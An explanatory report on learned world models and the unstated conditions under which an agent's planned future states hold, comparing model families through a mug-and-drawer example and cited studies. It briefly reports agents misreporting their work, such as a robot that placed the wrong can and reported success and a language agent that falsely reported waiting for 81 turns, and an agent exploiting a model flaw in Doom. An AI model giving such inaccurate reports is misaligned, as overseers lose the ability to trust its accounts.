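# World models in learned agents and the conditions under which their planned future states hold

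## What a planned future state is and what it depends on

A world model is a learned function that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. Robots, game-playing programs and software agents plan by trying out actions in a world model, keeping the ones whose predicted result matches their goal, and then carrying them out in the environment. The prediction holds only under certain conditions, some about the agent and its model and some about the rest of the world. Learned models seldom include these conditions in their output.

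The idea goes back to psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world in its head and tries out alternatives there before it acts. He added that any working model is "bound somewhere to break down" because it differs from the thing it imitates. In *World Models*, a machine learning paper, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a video game and then trained a player entirely inside the imitation.

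### Agents, models and plans

An agent is a person, robot or program that takes actions in an environment. The state is the complete description of that environment at one moment, including every object, position and velocity. No agent has access to the state. It receives only observations, such as camera frames and joint readings. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such models, traces the technical meaning of "world model" to a loop in which actions change the state, the state gives rise to observations, and observations inform the next action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far.

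A world model gives a probability distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$ over the next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and an action $a$. For example, it might take a view of a table and a proposed movement of a robot arm, and predict what the table will be like afterwards. A policy would take only the view and output a movement. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, therefore classes vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into motor commands, as primarily policies.

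Each such prediction covers one step. To look further ahead, the program feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, and repeats. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment, which is a useful distinction because rollouts easily diverge from trajectories. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes rollouts as "model-relative" because their reliability depends on the transitions the model has learned, as it has no direct access to the true ones. Many current models predict a latent state, a compact learned code for the scene, instead of pixels.

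Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, define planning broadly, as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. This report uses a narrower sense, in which the planner encodes the current observation, proposes many candidate sequences of actions, rolls each one out in the model and scores it. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the score compares the last predicted state with the goal. The agent then acts on the best candidate. Often it executes only the first few actions before observing again and replanning, which is called model predictive control. The planned future state is the state that the best candidate's rollout predicts and that the agent acts to bring about.

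A planned future state requires a prediction that the agent will reach it, as well as a goal. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner five-step rollouts on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks and placed the target either five or twenty steps ahead. At twenty steps, the rollout ends well before the target, so it doesn't predict that the robot will arrive. Even when they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success fell from 92% with the nearer target to 41% with the farther one. For distant targets, replanning raised the learned model's success only from 23% to 30%, while a rollout long enough to reach the target raised it to 47%.

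### The mug in the drawer

For example, a household robot in front of a table and a chest of drawers has to put away a mug that is on the table. The planner finds a rollout in which the arm opens the top drawer, grasps the mug, lowers it in, lets go and pushes the drawer shut. The last state in the rollout, "the mug is in the closed drawer", is the planned future state.

A planned future state comes about only if many things are true that the state itself does not include. If a robot plans to put a mug in a drawer, the drawer must be unlocked and the mug must fit, including its handle. The robot's grip must not slip on the way. The object it has located must be the mug, and must be where the robot thinks it is. Nobody may take the mug or fill the drawer with cutlery in the meantime. Each of these is a validity condition, which is anything that must be true for a planned future state to come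 about as predicted. Planning languages let a programmer write some of these conditions down as preconditions of an action, but more could always be added, such as the drawer having a bottom.

Even a word like "closed" needs a numeric threshold. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent write control programs for simulated robots and then studied the 413 episodes that failed. In 14 of them, the robot pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped. The benchmark counted the drawer as open only beyond 140 millimetres, but the instruction didn't include this threshold. Unstated success criteria like this account for 79 of the 413 failures.

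### Five kinds of validity condition

A formula helps to sort the list. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, write the real course of events as a product, with one factor per step for the agent's choice and one for the universe's response:

$$\prod_{k=t}^{T-1} p_\pi(a_k \mid s_k)\; p_\mu(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$$

A planner must use a belief state $\hat{s}$, computed from sensor readings, in place of the true state $s$; the learned model $p_f$ in place of the universe's response $p_\mu$; and a proposed action $a'$ in place of the action really taken. Each substitution can make the plan differ from reality, so the planned future state depends on perception, the accuracy of the model, and the actions the agent will really take. It also depends on two other parts of the formula, the starting state $s_t$, which may be unsuitable, and the part of the universe's response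 that doesn't depend on the agent's action, namely outside events and other agents.

| Kind of condition | What must be true | In the mug example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The facts at the outset allow the plan to work | The drawer is unlocked and the mug fits |
| Accuracy of the model | The environment responds to the actions as the model predicts | A drawer pushed that hard shuts and stays shut |
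| Actions really taken | The agent does what the rollout contains | The fingers close as planned, so that the grip holds |
| Outside events and other agents | Nothing else changes the facts that matter | Nobody takes the mug or blocks the drawer |
| Perception | The agent's estimate of the state matches the state | The object at the estimated spot is the mug |

Errors in the starting state are easy to confuse with errors in perception. If no sensor could have shown that the drawer was locked, the error was in the starting state, where the drawer was assumed to be unlocked. If the camera showed a keyhole turned to "locked" and the software misread it, the error was in perception.

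*OpenRUA* reports real failures of several kinds. Its coding agent had no separate world model, but it faced the same physical conditions that a planner would. Chu and colleagues attributed 75 failures to objects or forces beyond the robot's limits, such as objects about as wide as the gripper could open. The same tasks could succeed from other initial conditions, so these failures came from the starting state. In a handover, the agent chose an action that did not fit its own measurement. It measured a hammer's handle at 30 millimetres but then set the fingers to an opening of about half that, which squeezed the hammer out and made it fall. In another episode, the robot picked up the tomato can instead of the alphabet soup, placed it in the basket and reported success.

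An agent's perception can fail even when everything else is in order. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 simulated manipulation puzzles in two settings with the same scenes and physics. The strongest agent solved 86% when it could read the simulator's full state and 43% when it had only cameras and joint sensors. The first setting also allowed resets, while the second gave a single attempt, so perception does not explain the whole gap. A follow-up isolates perception better, using 15 puzzles that the agent had solved only with full access. Telling the agent the objects' locations raised its success rate by 4 percentage points, telling it their shapes raised it by 13, and telling it both raised it by 36. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, so knowing an object's location is of little use to a robot that has its shape wrong.

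Some failures can be classed as a model inaccuracy or an outside event only once the developers have said what the model is supposed to predict. In one *OpenRUA* task, a freezer door swung shut whenever the robot went to fetch another tray, and all ten failed attempts ran out of time. Such a door would expose an inaccuracy in a world model built to predict how doors move, but it would be an outside event for a model built to predict only what the robot's arm does.

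### Wrong predictions and failed conditions

Suppose the robot finishes and the mug is not in the drawer. The original prediction can be read as a conditional statement that if the conditions hold and the robot takes these actions, the mug will end up in the closed drawer. If the drawer was unlocked, the robot did everything in the plan, and nobody interfered, then the conditional was false and the world model made a wrong prediction. If the drawer was locked, the conditional did not apply and may still be true. A wrong prediction is a failure of the model's accuracy, but any of the other four kinds of failure can prevent the planned future state even when the prediction is right.

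Oh illustrates this with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. An observer predicts a splash, although the pool is outside the picture. If the pool were empty, the observer would still be right about what happens to people who dive into water.

An experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber gives a clear example of a wrong prediction. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a level of the game *Doom* for up to 2,100 time steps, and it practised only inside a learned model of the game. When the randomness of the model's predictions was at its lowest setting, the agent survived 2,086 steps on average in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random (210). The fault was in the model, where the monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did. The real game had not changed, and nobody had interfered. When the researchers turned the randomness up, the best agent survived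 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game, so changing the model was enough to fix the fault.

A locked drawer needs a different remedy. The robot can tug at the drawer before it picks up the mug, or ask for the key. Retraining the model on the failure could do harm, because if the lock is not visible in the camera image, the model will learn to predict that any drawer that looks like this one may not open.

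The outcome alone rarely shows which case occurred. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures, gives the example of a gripper that approaches the right mug, closes beside the handle and lifts nothing. Its annotators label this an execution failure, but under their rules such labels describe visible behaviour without establishing the cause. A wrong estimate of the mug's position and a badly controlled arm would look the same on video.

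### Twenty conditions at 98%

Now let the robot put away four mugs, with one condition of each kind per mug. That makes twenty conditions. If each holds with probability 98%, independently of the others, the probability that all of them hold is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

Each condition is very likely to hold on its own, but at least one fails one time in three. With eight mugs and forty conditions, the chance that they all hold drops to 45%. For all the conditions in the four-mug plan to hold 95% of the time, each would have to hold about 99.7% of the time.

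The same arithmetic appears in work on how AI agents perform on long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) assumes a constant failure rate, so that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and offers this as a baseline for comparison with real agents.

The 67% figure is only a baseline, because it assumes the conditions are independent, and they seldom are. The four mugs share a drawer and a camera. If the starting-state and perception conditions are the same for all four, only fourteen distinct conditions remain, and the probability that they all hold rises to 75%. Without any assumption about how the conditions are related, the probability that twenty conditions at 98% all hold is between 60% (if no two failures ever coincide) and 98% (if all the failures coincide). The 67% figure is near the low end of that range.

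Measurements on software agents show the same effect for steps rather than conditions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) chained up to twenty dependent tasks together. The model GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks on their own, which would predict a pass rate of about 35% for the full chain if the outcomes were independent. It achieved 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because a chain can pass despite errors at intermediate steps that no later step depends on. That leniency would not apply to a plan whose conditions are all strictly necessary, but the correlation between conditions still would.

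### Who needs to know the conditions

A user who knows that the plan requires the drawer to be unlocked can unlock it. An auditor investigating a failure needs to know which conditions the plan depended on and which of them held, or they can't tell whether a bad model or a locked drawer caused it. Another program needs the conditions in a form it can check, such as a contract. If a second robot has to fetch the mug later, "the mug is in the closed drawer" becomes part of its starting state, so a mistake in the first plan carries over into the second.

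*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It sent the question to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its planned future state depended on the question having reached the right colleague, which the agent never checked. The paper also examines 95 failed runs of teams of language-model agents, annotated by a language model. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on that evidence.

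## How learned world models represent future states

Most learned world models have an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, usually a camera frame, into a latent state. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes this design and two ways to use it to choose actions. In reinforcement learning, developers use the model beforehand to train a policy by trial and error, and the agent can then act without the model. In model predictive control, the agent plans with the model as it acts.

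Families of world models differ mainly in what information training requires the latent state to contain. If training leaves information out of the latent state, nobody can read it from a prediction later.

### Recurrent latent models

The best-known models of this kind belong to the Dreamer line of agents. For DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, split the state into a deterministic part $h_t$, which carries memory from one step to the next, and a random part $z_t$, which holds what the current frame adds:

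$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The first line computes the memory $h_t$ deterministically from the previous state and action. While the agent is acting, the encoder $q_\phi$ draws $z_t$ using the camera frame $x_t$. A rollout has no frames, so the model instead draws $\hat{z}_t$ from $p_\phi$ as a guess at what the encoder would have produced. Training brings the two distributions closer together. Other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the frame itself.

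For the robot with the mug, $h_t$ might record that the drawer opened three steps ago, and a later $\hat{z}_t$ might represent a closed drawer. The model learns whatever codes help reduce the training error, and nobody assigns their meanings.

DreamerV3's policy, called the actor, learns from rollouts that Hafner and colleagues call "imagined" trajectories. Starting from a recorded state, the actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and the two alternate for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the total reward after the last step. The agent discounts future reward by a factor of 0.997 per step, so if the reward were the same at every step, less than 5% of the discounted total would fall inside the rollout. The critic would estimate the rest as a single number, without predicting any further states.

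DreamerV3 acts by sampling from its actor, without looking ahead, so there is no planned future state to inspect. A developer who wants one has to run the model forward from the current state and decode the result. Hafner and colleagues showed that this is feasible by giving the model five frames and a full list of actions, then decoding 45 further frames. Such a video could show a drawer closing, but not what would have kept it from closing.

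Dreamer 4 uses a transformer in place of the recurrent network and produces the code for each frame by starting from noise and cleaning it up in four passes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play, without access to the game. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found any diamonds after learning from recordings alone.

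Two choices in Dreamer 4's training keep its predictions from depending on an unstated assumption that things will go well. Half of the training data came from stretches where the player accomplished a task. The researchers did not train the predictor on that half, "to avoid optimistic generations", since a model trained mostly on successes will predict success. They also kept information about the current task from affecting the predictions, so that only the actions could change them.

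Dreamer 4 predicts from the last 9.6 seconds of video, and in its predictions, objects in the player's inventory sometimes change from one moment to the next. A household robot with the same memory limit that found a drawer locked ten seconds ago would start its next rollout with no record of the attempt.

### Joint-embedding models

A model that has to reconstruct frames spends effort on details such as wallpaper. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) do without reconstruction. The encoder turns each frame into an embedding, which is a vector or grid of numbers, and the predictor only has to match the embedding of the next frame. This creates a loophole, because an encoder that gives every frame the same embedding makes prediction trivially easy. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, close it with a second term in the training loss:

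$$\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises a set of embeddings $Z$ whose distribution isn't Gaussian (bell-shaped). The resulting model has 15 million parameters, represents each frame with 192 numbers and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

To plan, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The encoder turns it into an embedding $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions whose last predicted embedding $\hat{z}_H$ comes closest to it:

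$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|_2^2$$

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC plans movements for real robot arms by comparing predicted embeddings with the goal's embedding, using absolute rather than squared differences. Its developers froze a pretrained video encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner that draws 800 candidate movements, predicts the embedding each would produce, keeps those closest to the goal and draws the next batch around them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, of at most about 13 centimetres, and the search starts again. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm always reached its target position, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved a cup to a new place in 80%. The model looked only one movement ahead, and for that last task people did the longer-range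 planning by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal.

V-JEPA 2.1 has an encoder that keeps more local detail than V-JEPA 2's. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) raised the model's success rate for grasping a cup from 70% to 80% by planning eight steps ahead instead of one, while V-JEPA 2 did worse with longer plans. They made ten attempts per skill, so the gain is one more successful grasp.

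The results of a larger simulated test by Alrasheed and colleagues also favour V-JEPA 2.1, which was the most consistent of five encoders. But with all five, models using five-step rollouts reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not change this range. Part of the problem is that the distance score relies on every good action making the state look more like the goal. In the mug example, the goal picture shows a closed drawer, so opening the drawer, which is a necessary first step, moves the state away from the goal.

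The goal picture is also ambiguous because a closed drawer looks the same with or without a mug in it. A rollout that ends with the mug behind the chest could score as highly as one that ends with it in the drawer.

It is hard to tell from these models' output what conditions a plan depends on. The distance to the goal gives neither the probability of success nor a list of what success requires. Every V-JEPA 2-AC plan depends on at least one condition missing from the output, the camera's position. The model isn't given this position, so it has to infer from the image which direction a command will move the arm, often without the robot's base in view. Its developers manually tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked.

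A developer can recover some named quantities with a probe, a small network trained to read them from the embedding. In a block-pushing task, Maes and colleagues used this method to recover the block's position with a correlation of 0.999 and its angle with a correlation of 0.990. A similar probe could detect whether a drawer is open in a predicted state. Training it would require labelled examples, so this method can recover only properties that someone has thought to label.

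Comparing a prediction with the next real frame can also help show whether the prediction holds, but too late to inform the plan. When the researchers teleported an object, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply only after the object had moved.

### Models of reward, value and policy

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts even less from its latent state. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an implicit model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning: the reward for the next move, the value of the resulting position (the total reward expected from there), and a policy that suggests which moves to examine. MuZero uses these predictions in a tree search. It tries moves in latent space, uses the predicted values and policy to choose which branches to extend, and then plays the move that the search favours.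 It reached superhuman strength in several games without access to their rules.

MuZero's training checks only its predictions of reward, value and policy. The latent state need not contain the position of a piece, or differ between two situations that have the same rewards, values and best moves. Suppose a robot trained this way earns a reward only when the mug is in the drawer. It can't earn the reward if the drawer is locked or has no bottom, so both situations could have the same latent state. The planned future state is then a node in the search tree with a value attached. A low value indicates that something is wrong, but not what, and there is no decoder to produce a picture of the state.

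TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to continuous movements. It has no decoder and chooses actions by their predicted reward and value. *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025) cites an earlier comparison that tested TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 on reaching visual goals without rewards. DINO-WM, a joint-embedding model, beat both. The test removed the signal that shapes TD-MPC2's state, so it is weak evidence about which family is better when rewards are available.

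### Video models

Video models represent future states as frames, which they generate from earlier frames plus a text prompt, a camera movement or a robot's action. Some respond live, such as Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene as the user moves through it.

A World Labs essay sorts products sold as "world models" by their output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, and its makers judge it by how convincing the images are. A simulator outputs the state itself, including geometry and physics that people and computer programs can use in computations. A planner outputs actions. By this scheme, Genie 3 and World Labs' own live video model, RTFM, are renderers. The essay illustrates the limits of rendering with a generated drone shot of a city, whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

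The division is useful, but latent models fit it badly. DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel predict a state, but nobody can measure an object such as a drawer in a vector of 192 numbers. "Planner" also covers both systems that search with a world model and policies that only map a camera image to a movement. World Labs expects the three types to merge because all three depend on the same knowledge of geometry and physics.

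Planning with a video model is possible but slow. *V-JEPA 2* compares its own model, V-JEPA 2-AC, with Cosmos, a video model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that was adapted to robot actions and used in the same search. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, even with a tenth as many candidates, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never grasped a cup or moved an object to a new place. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the cup in 60% of trials, though both models grasped a box in only 20%. Because a rival team ran the test and gave Cosmos fewer candidates, the result is better evidence that generating frames is slow than that video prediction is limited.

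Other planners use the video model less often. *Qantara* (2026) describes one system in which a separate policy proposes 100 action sequences, the video model predicts frames for each, and a hand-written rule measures how close a block ends up to its target.

When a world model predicts future states as video frames, people can see some errors that would not be visible in a vector. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 *Minecraft* tasks inside several learned models of the game. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in a video model called Oasis. In Oasis, after the player had placed a few blocks of a wall, large structures that nobody had built appeared around it. But frames contain only what a camera would record. For example, the bolt of a drawer's lock is out of view, so a predicted video of the drawer sliding open looks the same whether or not the model has taken the lock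 into account.

### Text and program code

A world model can also describe states in words. A language model works as a simulator when its prompt contains the current state, an action and a request for the result. Given a mug on a table, a closed drawer and a robot pulling the handle, it might output "The drawer slides open, unless it is locked." A second prompt can be used to rate the predicted state against the goal. Describing states in words suits agents that work on websites, where much of the state is already text. *Agentic World Modeling*, by Chu and colleagues, lists WebDreamer and CodeWM among the systems in this area.

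The words "unless it is locked" are a validity condition, and no other family so far can output one. But the language model may produce the clause because people often write such things about drawers. It may also leave out the condition that matters, or give one that has no effect on its other predictions. One test is to add to the prompt that the drawer is locked. If the model still predicts that the drawer opens, its prediction does not depend on the stated condition. Chu and colleagues make a general version of this test a criterion for world models, which they call intervention sensitivity.

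Program code is stricter. A person or a language model can write the robot's action as a function:

```python
def open_drawer(state):
    if state["drawer_locked"]:
        return state
    return {**state, "drawer_open": True}
```

The function's second line is the condition. A reader can find it, another program can evaluate it, and the function applies it every time. Symbolic planning languages do the same with hand-written preconditions. But this function has no line about cutlery jamming the drawer, so it predicts that a jammed drawer will open. Something also has to check the real drawer and set `drawer_locked` correctly.

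### How the families compare

| Family | What stands for the future state | Can a person read it? | Horizon | Can it state a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent (DreamerV3) | Memory vector and random codes | Yes, after decoding to frames | 16 steps in training, then a value estimate | No |
| Joint-embedding (V-JEPA 2-AC, V-JEPA 2.1, LeWorldModel) | Embedding of a future frame | Only through a probe or an added decoder | One to eight steps on real robots | No |
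| Reward, value and policy (MuZero, TD-MPC2) | Latent state with a value | Only the value | Depth of the search, then a value estimate | No |
| Video (Genie 3, Cosmos) | Frames | Yes | Long for viewing, one step in the Cosmos robot test | No |
| Text or code | Sentences or program variables | Yes | No fixed limit, though errors in text add up | Yes, but perhaps the wrong one or too few |

The leading systems of late 2026 often combine several approaches. Dreamer 4 is both a Dreamer agent and a model that people can play as live video. *Qantara* compares five models that predict video and robot actions together, including Cosmos Policy, which has two billion parameters. Four of the five predict pixels, and none searches for actions that lead to a given goal observation. Cosmos Policy comes closest, ranking a batch of proposed actions by a learned value. Qantara's own model has 21 million parameters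 and predicts embeddings instead of pixels, which lets it run such a search. For driving, *MORE* (2026) criticizes most joint-embedding planners for taking their state representation from video training and learning the effects of actions only afterwards. Its own model shapes the state for planning during video training.

A world model can also be combined with a vision-language-action policy. Alrasheed and colleagues used V-JEPA 2.1 to choose among eight actions that such a policy proposed, and success on sixteen simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. This suits a short-range model because the policy supplies the overall direction and the model only has to compare the near-term outcomes of the proposed actions.

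These combinations improve the prediction or the search, but they don't change the last column, because the planner still receives an embedding, a frame or a value.

### One future or a distribution

Suppose that locked and unlocked drawers look identical, and that 2% of the drawers in the training videos were locked. A model that outputs a single future has to settle on one answer for all of them. If training minimises the squared error, as in LeWorldModel, the best answer is the average

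$$0.98\,z_{\text{open}} + 0.02\,z_{\text{shut}},$$

which is an open drawer with a faint admixture of a shut one. If training minimises absolute differences, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, the best answer is the median, which is exactly $z_{\text{open}}$. The locked drawers then leave no trace in the prediction at all.

DreamerV3 outputs a distribution over future states. If it had learned this distribution well for a drawer that opens 98% of the time, about 98 of every 100 sampled rollouts would show the drawer opening and two would show it staying shut. *VJEPA* (2026), which is distinct from Meta's V-JEPA, extends this ability to joint-embedding models by learning an explicit distribution over future latent states. A planner can use such a distribution to estimate the risk of a plan and choose a safer one.

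It still can't find out what the risk depends on. Let $c$ stand for the circumstances that the input doesn't reveal, such as whether the drawer is locked. The true distribution over next states is then a sum over those circumstances:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_c p(c \mid s, a)\; p(s' \mid s, a, c)$$

The model learns only the left-hand side, which already sums over the circumstances. A 2% chance that the drawer stays shut could come from a lock in 2% of cases, a slipping grip in 2%, or each in 1%. All three give the same left-hand side, so the robot can't tell them apart even from a perfect distribution, though it would need a key for a lock and a firmer grip for a slip. Decoding the failed rollouts helps when the cause is visible, as when the fingers slide off the handle. It doesn't help when the drawer is locked, because the rollout shows only that the drawer stays shut.

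Real models don't predict a perfect distribution over future states. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into DreamerV3's codes to keep training stable, so every possible code has some probability, even if nothing in the environment could produce it. DreamerV3 also draws its codes independently given $h_t$. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes this as a potential limitation of such models, because they predict a product of separate distributions rather than a joint one. Suppose one code stood for an open drawer and another for a moved handle, each with an even chance, and the drawer couldn't open unless the handle moved. Independent draws would still pair an open drawer with an unmoved handle in a quarter of the rollouts, and a planner that counted those rollouts would treat an impossible outcome as a risk.

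An ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task, can estimate how much the models disagree, but the estimate doesn't identify the cause. To learn that a drawer's lock matters, someone has to make the lock an input, run the model with the drawer locked and then unlocked, and compare the results. If the model represents states as text or code, this takes one changed line. A latent model has no such input unless its developers knew to include it before training.

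## Why the conditions behind a prediction stay hidden

A world model with no input for whether a drawer is locked still contains an assumption about locks, which comes from the share of locked drawers in its training data. That assumption never appears in its output. Other conditions go unstated because of the habits of the people who supplied the data, the planner's search for the plan that scores best, or the planner's settings.

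### Averaging over what nobody recorded

When a model sums over circumstances that its input leaves out, it weights each one by how often it occurred in training. Suppose that pulling always opens an unlocked drawer and never opens a locked one, and that 98% of the training drawers were unlocked. The model then learns

$$p(\text{open} \mid \text{pull}) = 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.98.$$

If the robot moves to an office where half the drawers are locked and all of them look alike, the model still predicts 98% success, but the robot succeeds half the time. For a plan that requires opening three separate drawers, the model predicts 94% success, while the actual rate is 12.5%.

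The usual checks would not catch this. A test set from the same homes as the training data would confirm the 98%. Recording more drawers in those homes would only make the estimate more precise, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for 100 drawers and 0.14 for 10,000. If the developers added an equal number of recordings from offices, the model would predict 74%, which is wrong in both places. If something in the image, such as a steel desk, distinguished offices from homes, the model could predict 98% for homes and 50% for offices. But its output would not identify locks as the reason, and it would also predict 50% for a home with a steel desk.

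Memory helps once the robot has tried the drawer. A model that sees only part of the state has to infer the rest from past observations and actions, as Zidan and colleagues explain. Suppose an unlocked drawer sticks on one pull in 100. After one failed pull, Bayes' rule gives a 67% probability that the drawer is locked if the model uses the weights from training, and 99% if it uses the office's. Either figure justifies looking for a key, but the robot has to fail first. Information can also fade during a rollout. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a probe for task-relevant information scored 0.85 on states computed from real observations (0.5 is guessing) and 0.71 after 15 predicted steps, and ensemble disagreement did not reveal the loss.

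If the developers made the lock an input, the same problem would remain for every condition they did not think of. They could not list every condition that matters, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

### Data from people who knew which drawers were locked

A model can be just as wrong in the very office where its data came from. Suppose again that half the drawers are locked, but the staff know which ones. They pull an unlocked drawer whenever they need it, and pull a locked one by mistake only one time in 50. Among the recorded pulls,

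$$p(\text{open} \mid \text{pull}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 0.98.$$

A robot that pulls a drawer of its own choosing opens it half the time. Seeing a member of staff pull a drawer is evidence that it is unlocked, because that person knew. A robot gets no such evidence from its own decision to pull. In the notation of causal inference, where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action regardless of the circumstances $c$, the two probabilities are

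$$p(s' \mid a) = \sum_c p(c \mid a)\,p(s' \mid a, c), \qquad p(s' \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(s' \mid a, c).$$

They differ only in the weights. Training on recordings gives the left-hand one, and a planner needs the right-hand one.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) studies this problem in models that leave out some of what the policy observed. In its simplest example, an agent goes into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0, so an agent that hugs whatever it meets averages 0.25. But the training data come from an agent that mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. A model that is given the actions but not which bear the agent met therefore predicts a reward close to 1 for "visit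 the forest, then hug". If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner using this model still chooses the forest, where even the best possible policy averages only 0.5.

A model becomes more optimistic as the agent that supplied its data gets better. Rezende and colleagues showed this by computing the models that would result from 500 randomly generated policies. They found the same optimism in a learned model of a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right. A corrected model produced food in about half its rollouts, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected one produced it too often. In a small version of *Pac-Man*, planning with an uncorrected model earned less reward than planning with a corrected one.

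Without further assumptions, neither more data nor a more expressive model solves the problem, because recordings of actions and outcomes alone don't determine $p(s' \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$. Rezende and colleagues propose recording a variable through which everything the policy knew must pass to affect the action. One choice is the action that the agent intended before a random exploration step sometimes replaced it. The model learns to predict the intention, and to predict outcomes given both the intention and the action, so it can undo the weighting. This requires an agent that sometimes acts against its intention. Developers can log such a variable for a robot that learns from its own attempts, but a video of office staff has no record of what the staff knew. The correction also covers only a change of policy, so it would not help a robot that moved to an office with more locks.

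A related mistake occurs in sequence models such as Decision Transformer, which learn from recordings labelled with the total reward that followed. The user asks for a high reward, and the model outputs the action that usually came before one. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this can fail badly when the outcome depends on chance, because some of the recorded high rewards came only from luck. Suppose half the staff fetch the key first, which takes 20 seconds and always works, and the other half yank the drawer, which takes 10 seconds but works only if the drawer is unlocked. If a user asks for the mug to be away in 10 seconds, the model yanks every time, because every 10-second recording shows a yank, and it fails on the half of the drawers that are locked. The validity condition, that the drawer is unlocked, happened to hold in all the 10-second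 recordings.

### Searching for the best-looking plan

Even if a model's errors are random and too high as often as too low, a planner that compares many candidates will tend to choose one that the model overrates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. For example, if 1,000 plans each work half the time, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the largest overestimate will average about 3.2 standard deviations, or 16 points. The best-looking plan will therefore appear to work about 66% of the time on average. With ten plans, the figure would be about 58%.

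Search is still worth doing when the plans really differ. Suppose the true success rates also vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winning plan then appears to have a 73% success rate but actually has a 61% rate, so half of its apparent advantage is real. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the overestimate for the winner among $N$ equally good candidates as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. For 1,000 candidates this gives 3.7 standard deviations, a little above the exact average. An error that affects all candidates equally doesn't matter, because it doesn't change which plan is chosen.

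Missing conditions harm planning more than noise does. Suppose the drawer jams when the robot pulls it by one corner, the model has no record of this, and that corner is the nearest part to reach. If ten of the 1,000 candidate plans pull by the corner, the model is wrong about only 1% of the plans, but those plans score best, so it is wrong about the chosen plan every time. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), this happens whenever optimization concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data. A low average error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the model is right about the plan the robot will carry out. The agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in their model of *Doom* found such an error, a way of playing in which the monsters never fired.

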